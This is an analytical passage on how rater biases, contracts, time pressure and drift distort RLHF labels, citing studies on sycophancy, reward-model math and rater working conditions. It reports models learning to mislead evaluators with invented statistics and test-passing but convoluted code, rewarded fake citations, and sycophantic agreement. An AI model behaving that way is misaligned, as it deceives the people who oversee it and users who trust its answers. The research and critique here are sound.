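For confident answers, there is more direct evidence that the error comes from the raters. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative. Other instructions varied the complexity of the language. One group of crowdworkers scored the resulting 1,500 responses for quality, a second marked specific errors and a third rated how assertive each response was. The researchers also checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error to estimate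 the true error rate.

The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive responses. They reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious responses were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. Quality scores also rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68). Hosking and colleagues note that this correlation doesn't show which causes which, since good answers may sound more confident.

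An earlier part of the study suggests why tone has this effect. The researchers sometimes showed crowdworkers a response that a model had written for a different prompt. This made the response irrelevant but no less true, and the instructions told raters to judge truth regardless of the request. The crowdworkers still marked more factual errors in it. They seem to have formed an overall impression first and let it influence their answers about details. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes similar habits among its evaluators, who skimmed for keywords and, when an answer was fluent, tended to fill in its gaps and explain away its contradictions.

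The researchers who designed the experiment also produced the labels used to set the "true" error rates, and they concede that these labels are not strictly unbiased. Their evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive is even weaker. It comes from comparing Llama 2, a Meta model trained with RLHF, with other companies' models. Llama 2 sounded more assertive at the same level of quality, but the models also differed in many other ways.

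### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are false. A 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia cite this finding in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) and work out when such a bias makes a model more sycophantic after training than before.

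Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and sort the starting model's possible responses into those that agree with the user and those that correct the mistake. Let a be the share that agree. With the penalty strength β as above, training changes this share by

a(1 − a)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here r is the reward model's score, m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over agreeing responses, m₀ is its average over correcting responses, and Z is its average over all responses. Agreement increases exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. When the starting model almost always corrects the user, a(1 − a) is close to zero, so training increases agreement only slightly unless agreeing responses score much higher than correcting ones.

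When the penalty is strong, the condition becomes simpler: agreement increases if agreeing responses have the higher average score. Shapira and colleagues trace this back to the labels. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters correctly, agreeing responses have the higher average score exactly when the average of

log[P / (1 − P)]

is positive, where P is the probability that raters prefer a given agreeing response to a given correcting one, and the average runs over all such pairs.

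The effect of weak optimisation on sycophancy depends on how strongly raters prefer one response to the other, as well as on which wins more pairs. Suppose that raters prefer the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the correction is excellent. In log-odds, the first nine pairs contribute 0.41 each and the tenth contributes −4.60, so the average is about −0.09. Weak optimisation would then reduce sycophancy, even though the agreeing response won nine of the ten pairs.

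A weaker penalty can reverse the outcome again, because e^(r/β) gives great weight to the few highest scores. Suppose every correcting response scores 0, while 90% of agreeing responses score −0.2 and the other 10%, which are especially charming, score +0.5. Agreement has the lower average score, and a model that starts at 50% agreement ends at 47% with β = 1, but at 94% with β = 0.1.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added a mistaken hint from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. They then had a model write several responses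 to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of responses grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreeing responses scored higher on average and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

So the reward favoured correction on most prompts. The experiment also measured reward models, not the raters behind them. In controlled pairs of answers from Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the more flattering answer only about half the time, while commercial language models acting as judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. Those answers flattered the user openly ("You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!"), which may put people off more than quiet agreement does.

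Shapira and colleagues separate two reasons why raters may favour agreement. A rater may find the agreeable answer kinder or more supportive without sharing the user's belief, or may hold the same false belief and so mistake the correction for an error. The second reason should matter most when people rate answers to prompts they wrote themselves. The researchers therefore conjecture, but did not test, that models trained on such ratings become more sycophantic than models trained on the ratings of independent labellers. If they are right, a paid rater who judges strangers' prompts has an advantage over a user who rates their own conversation.

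### Answers that raters cannot check

Raters share some errors because the task makes them hard for anyone to catch. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) uses invented references as its example. Raters can tell invented references from real ones only by looking them up, which takes longer than the rest of the judgement. If they skip that step, training rewards answers that look sourced, whether or not the references are real.

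Wen, Zhong and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on this problem, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then asked people to judge work the models produced before and after RLHF. Thirty-five evaluators hired through Upwork had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a passage was correct, and could see a model's argument for one of the answers. Ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

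RLHF made people approve the output more often, by between 6 and 14 percentage points, but hardly improved its correctness. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose sharply:

| Task and reward used in training | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, reward model trained on general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
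| Programming, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF, the question-answering model supported wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. The programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that passed the three to five tests an evaluator typically thought of. Evaluators worked at least as hard on the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds, compared with 540 before RLHF) and writing slightly more tests.

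The evaluators in the programming study tended to make the same mistakes. Their verdicts correlated at 0.49 with whether a program was correct, but at 0.63 with each other. If correctness alone had linked them, two evaluators' verdicts would have correlated at only about 0.24 (0.49 × 0.49). The evaluators were therefore also responding to something else that they all saw. The most likely candidate is whether a program passed a few simple tests, which correlated at 0.59 with their verdicts.

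Later work has cast doubt on whether these results apply to ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the training code and found that it had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model's input left out the passage entirely. Neither the reward model nor the model being trained could tell right answers from wrong ones, so training could only make the answers more persuasive. The code had also truncated about a third of the prompts in the programming task.

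Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with a newer model, Llama 3.1, and gave both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original experiment had found no improvement. When they kept the new model but restored the shortened passages, accuracy barely rose above chance, though it no longer fell while the reward increased. They repeated only the general chat preferences setting, one of three, and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but argue that the original experiment exaggerates how much misleading behaviour appears when the set-up is sound.

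The original figures are therefore a poor estimate of what RLHF usually does. They are still a good guide to how people respond to a model that has learned to please a judge who cannot see the evidence. The replication also found that a more capable model can learn to answer correctly when the judge has the evidence. It doesn't show what happens when a rater has the evidence but lacks the time or knowledge to use it, which becomes more common as models take on harder work.

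### Correcting the reward

A developer who knows about a bias can try to remove it from the reward. The simplest method for length is to subtract a fixed amount for every token (a word or part of a word) the model writes. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues tested this in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. They ran the training four times each with no penalty, a moderate penalty and a strong penalty.

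The strongest length penalty shortened the average response from 204 tokens to 170, as intended, and left accuracy on multiple-choice questions unchanged. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became a less reliable indicator of whether it was right. This is probably because doubts and qualifications take up words, so a length penalty discourages them, and reward models tend to score their absence as confidence. RLHF without the penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, so in this experiment the penalty caused both changes. This is also evidence against the idea that RLHF always makes models more assertive, though stated confidence is a narrower measure than tone.

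Agreement with the user can also be correlated with length. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, so penalising length could favour them. However, sycophancy did not change measurably in the training experiment.

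Developers usually check a correction by scoring a fixed set of responses before and after it. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can distinguish a correction that worked from one that moved the bias elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response in the set, because the trained model writes new responses that depend on the model it started from. They surveyed 30 published works on corrections and found that none reported enough to show that a bias was gone. They recommend using the corrected reward to train at least two different models, or to select the best responses from each, and then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the resulting responses.

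Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the exaggerated answer was always rejected. Disagreement between reward models and people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with no loss on a standard benchmark for reward models. That benchmark uses a fixed set of responses, so it does not measure how a language model trained with the improved reward would behave.

Corrections can also go too far. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published method that had cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across a whole test set. After the correction, the four strongest reward models tended to score shorter answers to the same prompt higher. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses a test that compares a concise correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length and a correct answer more than twice as long. A sound reward model should rank both correct answers above the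 wrong one, which is a more sensible target than indifference to length.

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy, or agreement with false beliefs. It subtracts β · log(m₁/m₀) from the score of every agreeing response whenever that number is positive. In the example where agreement rose to 94%, subtracting 0.27 would have kept it at 50%. The correction does not remove sycophancy already present in the starting model, and it requires a program that reliably recognises agreement, including implied agreement. The researchers did not test it in training.

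### Helping raters to check

All of these corrections require someone to notice the bias first. When raters cannot tell that an answer is wrong, the developer has to improve the raters' judgement itself.

The obvious remedy is to give raters more time. In the study by Wen and colleagues, groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the answer key for the reading questions, so people can find the right answers. Evaluators with three minutes were wrong on 41–43% of outputs before RLHF and on 48–59% after it. The difference may not be due to time alone, because the answer key also pooled several people's judgements. The study also did not vary the time limit, so it doesn't show how many extra minutes would be worth paying for.

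Expertise helps less than one might expect when time is short. The student programmers had relevant training, and they were paid $9 for a confident correct verdict but as little as $1 for a mistake. Nine of the ten still made more errors when judging the model's output after RLHF than before. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, the researchers found factual errors that crowdworkers had missed, but they also checked with unusual care, and the study does not separate the effect of care from that of knowledge.

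Asking raters to explain their choices is cheaper, but the explanations are weak evidence that the labels are right, because people can defend choices they didn't make. Wu had 50 people compare pairs of responses and justify each choice. In 200 cases, Wu secretly showed them the response they had rejected when asking for the justification. Participants noticed only 9% of the time. One, who had compared two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star, praised the rejected one as "specific and accurate" although it contained factual errors.

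A language model can also critique each answer, pointing out possible mistakes for the rater to verify. Checking one specific claim about a program is often much quicker than searching the whole program for an unknown fault. If critiques exposed half of the wrong programs that evaluators accepted after RLHF, the share accepted would fall from 48% to 24%. This gain is hypothetical, and it assumes that false alarms don't lead raters to reject good answers.

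Wen and colleagues recommended such help, along with model-written test cases and debates between models. They also noted that most studies of these methods had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors, the kind that matter here. Critiques help with such errors only if the critic can find those the rater can't. Training the critic on raters' approval risks repeating the original problem, since raters may approve of a persuasive false criticism as much as a true one.

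The critic also has to hold its position when a rater objects. Wu asked language models to choose between two responses, then put explicit social pressure on them to change their choice. Among the 13 models with a clean test, the median model gave up its choice in 91% of cases. A critic that behaved like this would usually withdraw a correct warning when a mistaken rater disagreed with it.

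## How contracts, deadlines and outsourcing affect the labels

A rater's contract determines who pays for the time it takes to check an answer. If a vendor pays by the hour without a limit, the developer bears the cost of a slow, careful judgement, but a rater who receives a fixed payment per task earns less per hour by taking longer.

Much of what is known about these contracts in the United States comes from raters themselves. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Google workers' union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 people who rate, write or label material for AI systems and interviews with 15 of them, conducted between April and July 2025. The groups recruited participants through union members, social media and worker networks, so people with complaints may be overrepresented. The survey is good evidence of how the work is arranged, but it did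 not examine any labels.

### Paying by the task

The median respondent earned $15 an hour. About 69% had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of them said it was often too short to do the task accurately. A rater at the vendor Telus explained that the target also limits pay, because someone who spends ten minutes on a video with a five-minute allowance is paid for five minutes. At $14 an hour, that person earns $1.17 for the video, or $7 an hour.

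On some projects at the vendor Outlier, raters earn nothing for a task they don't finish within the time limit. One former rater described having two hours to provoke a model into misbehaving, with no pay for those who failed. These terms give raters a reason to report a doubtful case as a success.

Online platforms pay per task, and only if the client accepts the work, according to Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, a 2026 investigation for the research organisation SOMO. Suppose a rater thinks response B is better but expects seven in ten reviewers to prefer A. The rater can then expect to be paid 70% of the time for choosing A, but only 30% of the time for choosing B. A rater who follows this incentive records a guess about the reviewer's opinion. The rater and reviewer then agree more often, but the developer no longer learns anything new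 from having a second judgement.

Raters often have to guess what reviewers want. Only 14% of respondents said their employer had made it completely clear how to stay in good standing, and some never learned why a reviewer had rejected their work. The reviewer may also know less than the rater. A former Outlier rater with expertise in business said that someone without that expertise had marked down a response, and that managers advised raters to raise their average by doing more tasks instead of appealing. Raters also risk losing income, as 31% of respondents had been suspended, usually without pay.

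### Time pressure at GlobalLogic

GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Hitachi, supplies raters who evaluate Google's Gemini models. It employs some of them directly and others through at least seven subcontractors. Outlook Business, summarising a WIRED investigation, reported that GlobalLogic first paid its full-time "super raters" $28 to $32 an hour, then hired more through outside contractors at $18 to $22. Generalist raters reportedly earned even less, although their tasks were becoming more complex.

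One rater employed by the subcontractor Digitive told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that she checked facts all day, had five minutes per task and had her times closely monitored. Another recalled that the person in charge of rating projects for Google warned at a meeting, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job". The stated reason was that the contractor had not yet secured the project.

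A vendor's dependence on a few clients helps explain such warnings. Silva found that Google uses about 15 companies for data work, while a single client can provide between 14% and 48% of a vendor's revenue. In 2023, US raters on Google's contract with Appen won a pay rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Google ended the contract, which had brought in about 30% of Appen's revenue, in 2024 and said it did so to improve efficiency. Whatever the reason, other vendors could see how much revenue they might lose if a client found them slow or expensive.

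Raters faced this pressure before Gemini. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* summarised a Bloomberg report on Appen and Accenture workers who reviewed answers from Bard, Gemini's predecessor, very quickly for as little as $14 an hour.

### Whether haste changes the labels

Raters at several vendors describe the same pressure, but studies that measured labels have less consistent results. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels that an AI system had suggested. Those who spent more time were more accurate and missed fewer mistakes, but they also changed more labels that were already right. Careful people may both work slowly and judge well, so this does not show that a hurried rater would improve with more time. Accurate and inaccurate annotations also took the same average time, 55 seconds.

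Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, found no meaningful link between speed and agreement when three native speakers of Setswana judged the sentiment of 3,565 tweets. Agreement fell as the work went on, by more than 0.32 in kappa between batches. Two of the three showed changes in their runs of identical labels that suggest they were labelling without much thought. For this task, fatigue or boredom seems a more likely problem than speed.

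Neither study examined work close to that at GlobalLogic. A tweet takes seconds to read and usually requires no research, whereas a rater who checks facts has to find and read sources. The former Outlier rater described a five-minute target for essay-length responses, which may leave no time to verify anything. A direct test would give the same comparisons to raters randomly assigned short or long time limits, pay both groups the same hourly rate, and compare their labels with carefully checked answers.

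In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, more than 60% of respondents at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on because the time limit was too short, and 33% did so frequently every week. This keeps these raters from rushing a label, but it also changes which prompts receive labels. If raters skip long answers, the data will contain fewer judgements of them, or more of those judgements will come from people willing to rush.

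### Training, secrecy and unfamiliar subjects

Raters also need to know what they are judging and by what standard. Only 15% of respondents considered their training highly effective, and 46% said that at least several times a week they received tasks they had not been adequately trained for. One GlobalLogic rater described getting almost no training and having to reach 97% accuracy based on written guidance that did not cover the range of answers raters saw.

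Poor training could plausibly damage labels. In *Bias in the Loop*, accuracy was only 31% when finding a mistake required a conceptual understanding of the labelling rules, but the study did not test whether better training would have helped. Training may also affect how raters use a scale, which is one possible reason raters from Nvidia's two vendors differed in how often they gave strong verdicts.

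Secrecy also keeps raters from knowing what their work is for. A Digitive rater said that nobody would explain what the company was collecting or why. A rater who does not know whether a model is meant for schoolchildren or doctors has to guess how much detail a good answer needs. If everyone on a project makes the same wrong guess, their labels will share the same error. This is a reasonable inference from how the work is organised, but the survey does not measure it.

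GlobalLogic's raters were previously told to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. A new rule from Google told them not to skip such prompts, but to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they lacked knowledge of the subject. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful material that they had not signed a consent form to see. TechCrunch first reported the rule in December 2024, from internal guidance, and Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* quoted the old and new wording.

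One rater objected that the point of skipping was to give the task to someone better qualified. Google replied that raters also assess style, format and other matters, so a person without medical training can still notice that a medical answer is badly laid out. This is reasonable if Google keeps the separate judgements and the notes. If it combines them into one overall score, a rater who could not have spotted the error can raise the score of a false but well-presented answer. Even separate judgements can influence each other, as they did among the crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues.

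Google also said that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, taken together, help it measure how well its systems work. This separates evaluation from training. A rating used only for evaluation goes into a report that engineers read, but it can still influence a model. If Google releases one of two versions because raters scored it higher, the ratings have affected what users get without entering the training data.

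Google's statement covered raters across many of its products and did not explain how it used any particular set of Gemini ratings. According to Outlook Business, raters gave WIRED a different account, saying their work was training the system that might replace them. The Nation (2025) reported that GlobalLogic assigns workers to support Google engineers on projects that include Gemini, which fits either account. The effect of the skipping rule on Gemini is therefore unknown. To measure it, Google would have to compare ratings from people with and without the relevant expertise, then trace how it used those ratings.

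### Knowing who did the rating

A vendor that hires people remotely may never meet the person behind an account. An identity check at registration establishes who opened the account, but not who uses it later. Its owner could share or sell it, perhaps to someone in a country where the vendor pays less or does not recruit. The labels would then be recorded under the wrong nationality, language or qualification. One person with several accounts could also submit several judgements that look independent. Anyone who controls an account can also enter deliberately false labels. Checks on identity and consistency reduce this risk but do not remove it.

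Raters can also hand the work to a chatbot. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, measured this among paid survey respondents in July and August 2025. They recruited 250 US residents with approval rates above 98% from Prolific, a platform designed for academic research, and Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an older marketplace for small online jobs. The survey asked for opinions about drones and recorded keystrokes, copying and pasting. The researchers suspected AI use when people copied at least ten words from the survey and pasted in at least ten from elsewhere, pasted text as many times as there were open questions, or admitted using AI.

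| Platform and version of the survey | Participants | Suspected of using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific, 5 minutes | 50 | 8% |
| Prolific, 10 minutes | 50 | 2% |
| Prolific, 5 minutes, with a request not to use AI | 50 | 0% |
| MTurk, 5 minutes | 49 | 83.7% |
| MTurk, 5 minutes, with copying and pasting disabled | 51 | At least 27.5%, estimated by other signs |

The three Prolific results were four people, one person and nobody, which are too close to show that the request worked. The gap between the platforms is too large to be due to chance. On MTurk, 40.8% of participants in the standard survey also had internet addresses closely related to another participant's, compared with none on Prolific. Xu and Malkin suggest this may indicate coordinated participation. One person could have used several accounts, but people who share a network can also have similar addresses.

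Disabling copy and paste did not solve the problem. In that version, 29.4% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question, and 13.7% sent no keystroke data, which suggests they had altered or switched off the monitoring.

These rates come from short surveys, not AI training. Vendors that interview raters and monitor their screens may have far less chatbot use, while a specialist with an hour of writing to do has more to gain from a chatbot. Older studies also found large differences. Xu and Malkin cite an estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues that 33% to 46% of MTurk workers used a language model for a summarising task, and another study in which 34% of online participants admitted using one.

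*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers through crowdsourcing, 44 had seen answers that they believed came from AI. Because this figure includes researchers who noticed only one case, it does not show what share of answers was involved. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

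Researchers rely on uncertain signs to detect AI use. Of the 44 researchers, 28 treated unusually fast work as a warning. Yet in Xu and Malkin's study, suspected AI users took a median of 607 seconds, compared with 372 for the others, though the difference was not statistically significant. After finding suspect answers, 17 of the 44 researchers rejected workers' submissions, seven withheld payment, seven reported workers and seven confronted them. An honest worker whose writing resembles AI output can therefore lose money, while someone who edits AI output may go undetected. Six researchers kept suspect answers in their data and treated them like any others.

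AI use can change written work. Xu and Malkin found that suspected AI answers were longer and more alike than the others. Suspected users also did worse on a reading question, which 67% answered correctly, compared with 91% of the rest. The platform may account for much of this, because comparing suspected users with everyone else is almost the same as comparing MTurk with Prolific. Of the 46 suspected users in these comparisons, 41 came from MTurk, while only eight of the 153 other participants did.

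For AI training, pasted text matters most when raters write example answers or scoring criteria, because the developer is paying for an expert's knowledge and gets a chatbot's instead. Raters give preference labels by clicking, so a record of pasting would not reveal that a rater had asked a chatbot which response was better. Such labels would also add the chatbot's biases to the training data, such as the tendency to favor flattery that Bharadwaj and colleagues measured.

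### Strain that raters share

Working conditions could also change what raters prefer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that stress shifts raters' preferences towards quick emotional validation. In their proposal, the stress may come from earlier safety work, where raters spent weeks labelling violent or abusive material, or from comparisons that involve prompts about self-harm, abuse or violence.

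A small shift in the labels could have a visible effect after training. Suppose, using made-up figures, that raters make 20% of labels under strain, and that strain raises the chance of choosing the more validating answer by 15 percentage points. If raters would otherwise choose each of two answers half the time, they now choose the validating one 53% of the time, and the reward model scores it about 0.12 higher. With the penalty strength β at 0.1, a model that wrote both answers equally often before training would ideally write the validating one 77% of the time afterward.

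This is a hypothesis with an audit plan but no direct test yet. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, not from comparing answers. In a survey of US conditions by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 70% of respondents said their employers had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content, and 62% had no mental health support from their employer. The survey contains no evidence that these conditions changed anyone's preferences.

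The audit would examine models' answers to 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases. Software would measure how early each answer validates the user and its ratio of validation to advice. If strain had shaped the training data, answers should be heavily validating on distressing prompts and close to normal on neutral ones. General training for friendliness should instead make answers warmer on all prompts.

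Such a pattern could still have other explanations, including a developer's deliberate choice to make a model supportive in a crisis. The proposed pilot compares three training stages of one open model, Tulu 3, and checks only whether the measurements work. Testing the cause would require records of what individual raters had seen and how their choices changed, or an experiment comparing raters in neutral and stressful conditions.

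### When 1,000 labels count as 20

Shared working conditions can also make labels less informative without biasing them in any particular direction. Raters on the same team may have the same manager, deadline and recent tasks. If these make their choices correlated, each additional label from that team partly repeats the earlier ones.

For n labels on one item, with the same correlation ρ between every pair, the effective number of independent labels is

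n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each label has variance s², the sum of n labels has variance ns² from the labels themselves plus n(n − 1)ρs² from the correlation between them. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average, (s²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ). Independent labels would give s²/n, so the correlation has the same effect as dividing the number of labels by 1 + (n − 1)ρ.

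With 1,000 labels and a correlation of 0.05, the divisor is 50.95 and the effective number is 19.6, so the labels carry about as much information as 20 independent ones. Buying 10,000 labels from the same group instead raises the effective number only to 19.96, because it can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 20 here.

Correlation between raters' judgments makes a result less reliable. If 55% of 1,000 independent raters prefer response A, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, and the lead is unlikely to be chance. If the raters' judgments have a correlation of 0.05, the standard error is about 11 points, and another team, or the same team in another week, could easily prefer B.

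Developers seldom buy 1,000 labels for one comparison. Five labels with the same correlation are equivalent to 4.2 independent ones, so little information is lost on any single item. More is lost when a developer pools thousands of labels to answer a general question, such as whether people prefer cautious medical advice, and most of the labels come from a few large teams. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 raters in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, which is equivalent to about 48 independent judgements. They note that nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF raters, so these values are also hypothetical.

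In the Setswana study, Abdulmumin and colleagues found that agreement between raters (kappa) was 0.98 for tweets labelled within a minute of each other, but 0.65 when the labels were more than a day apart. Raters who work at the same time may be following the same recent instructions, or they may be talking to each other. If they are talking, some of the near-perfect agreement comes from recording one shared judgement several times.

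A developer can recover much of the lost information by collecting labels from several unconnected groups. If ten such groups supply 100 labels each, and the correlation of 0.05 exists only within groups, the same 1,000 labels carry as much information as about 168 independent ones, instead of 20. The groups have to be separate in practice, with different managers and schedules, and ten subcontractors under one vendor may not be.

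## How the rating standard changes over time

A response that raters approve one year may count as a violation the next. Value drift is a change over time in the standard reflected in raters' labels, and it has five main causes. A developer may rewrite the guidelines, or vendors may interpret the same guidelines differently. People with other views may replace raters who leave, and raters who stay may judge differently as they gain experience or tire. Models may also produce new kinds of answers that the existing guidelines do not cover.

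### When developers rewrite the rules

Raters who worked on Google's Gemini models through GlobalLogic described a deliberate change in what the models were allowed to say. Varsha Bansal spoke to ten current and former GlobalLogic employees for a Guardian article, which Antonio Casilli, a sociologist quoted in it, reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). One of the employees, Rachael Sawyer, said the old rules had barred Gemini from using racial slurs at all. From February 2025, it could repeat a slur the user had typed but could not introduce one itself. In April, raters received a GlobalLogic document that applied the same distinction to hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material, violence, gore and lies.

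Suppose a user asks for a translation of an abusive message that contains a slur. By Sawyer's account, a translation that kept the slur would have been a violation in January but acceptable in March.

Google denied that its policies on hate speech had changed. But in December 2024 it had added a clause to its rules on prohibited uses of generative AI that allows exceptions "where harms are outweighed by substantial benefits to the public", for example in art or education. Bansal thinks the distinction between generating hate speech and repeating it may come from this clause. The denial and the raters' account could both be true, because a company can keep its policy and still change how raters apply it. The Guardian saw the new document, but the description of the old rule comes from Sawyer's memory. It is also unclear whether Google or GlobalLogic decided on the change.

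Reporters have seen both the old and new versions of Meta's chatbot rules. *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, a Reuters article published by Global News in August 2025, described an internal document of more than 200 pages that defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots. The document, which Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved, permitted romantic or sensual conversations with children. After Reuters asked about these passages, Meta removed them and called them erroneous and inconsistent with its policies. It had not revised other passages that Reuters questioned, and it declined to give Reuters the new version.

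Business Insider later obtained guidelines that Meta's contractors were reportedly using. According to Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots*, the guidelines prohibit romantic roleplay if the user is a minor or asks the chatbot to play one, but allow chatbots to discuss abuse as a topic.

According to Meta, this was a correction. But a new document does not change labels that raters have already made. Neither article reports whether contractors had labelled anything under the deleted passages or whether Meta had such labels redone.

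Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI write in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that human safety labels can become outdated as guidelines change to reflect models' abilities and users' behaviour, and that relabelling is slow and expensive. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) describes more recent internal OpenAI instructions for contractors to train ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to avoid presenting itself as human. These instructions seem to be a response to the sycophancy of OpenAI's 4o model, which lawsuits had already blamed for users' suicides. Cox does not describe an earlier version of the instructions, so the date and size of any change are unknown.

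### When vendors read the same rules differently

When guidelines don't cover a point, raters may settle it themselves. In an experiment by Mu and colleagues, some raters ranking responses to requests about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries. A vendor with only American raters might never notice this problem, while another might tell its raters to check the user's location. If a developer moved work from the first vendor to the second, the standard would change even though the guidelines had not.

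A team can also settle on its own interpretation of the guidelines. GlobalLogic gave the same cases to several raters and held meetings when their ratings differed. One worker told Bansal that "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers". The labels then agree, but they reflect the interpretation of whoever won the argument, and that person may not be there next month. The same worker said that the guidelines changed too rapidly to enforce consistently, so labels from a single week may follow two versions of the rules.

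### When the pool of raters changes

Suppose that 70% of one group of raters approve of a response, but only 40% of another group do. If the first group makes up 80% of the pool, overall approval is

0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%

The vendor then recruits until the two groups are equal in size, and approval falls to

0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40% = 55%

The mix of raters has changed, but no rater has changed their mind. If "approve" means preferring the response to one particular alternative, the response's fitted score lead over that alternative falls from about 0.58 to 0.20. Suppose the model starts out equally likely to write either response and the penalty strength β is 0.1. The ideal trained model would then write this response 99.7% of the time with labels from the old pool and 88% with labels from the new one. If the first group's share fell below a third, the majority would reject the response.

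A stricter standard could produce the same fall. If the pool stays at 80/20 and approval drops by nine points in each group, to 61% and 31%, overall approval is again 55%. To tell the two causes apart, the developer can calculate each group's new approval rate and combine the rates in the old proportions. The result is 64% if only the pool has changed and 55% if the raters have become stricter. This works only if the developer knows which characteristic divides the raters and has recorded it.

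Pools of raters can change quickly. GlobalLogic had 25 super raters in 2023 and later almost 2,000, according to workers who spoke to Bansal. After layoffs that began in early 2025, about 1,500 super raters and generalists remained. Cox's *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026) reported that some OpenAI projects include more than ten thousand contractors, and that vendors dismiss those they catch using AI. If the dismissed raters' scores had reflected a chatbot's bias toward flattery, flattering answers would get lower ratings after they left. Neither report measures how turnover affected the labels.

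### When individual raters change

A rater's reliability can change within one session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses records from 2,571 crowdworkers who each sorted 200 images into categories, with ten attention checks mixed in. One worker was almost perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Another improved at first, stayed almost perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered. The second worker passed the attention checks, so such checks can miss gradual changes. The researchers chose these two workers because their accuracy drifted, so the examples do not show how common drift is.

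Abdulmumin and colleagues found that agreement among three raters of Setswana tweets declined over about ten weeks. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh, with the steepest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, between the fourth and fifth. Most disagreements were about whether a tweet was negative or neutral, which is harder to judge when political comments are indirect or ironic. Tweet length had little effect on agreement. The raters were students, and the fifth batch coincided with deadlines and tests.

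The fall in agreement shows that the raters' standards diverged, but not whose standards changed or in which direction. If all three had become stricter together, agreement could have stayed at 0.92. Detecting such a shared change requires the same raters to judge the same items again.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* did this on a small scale.

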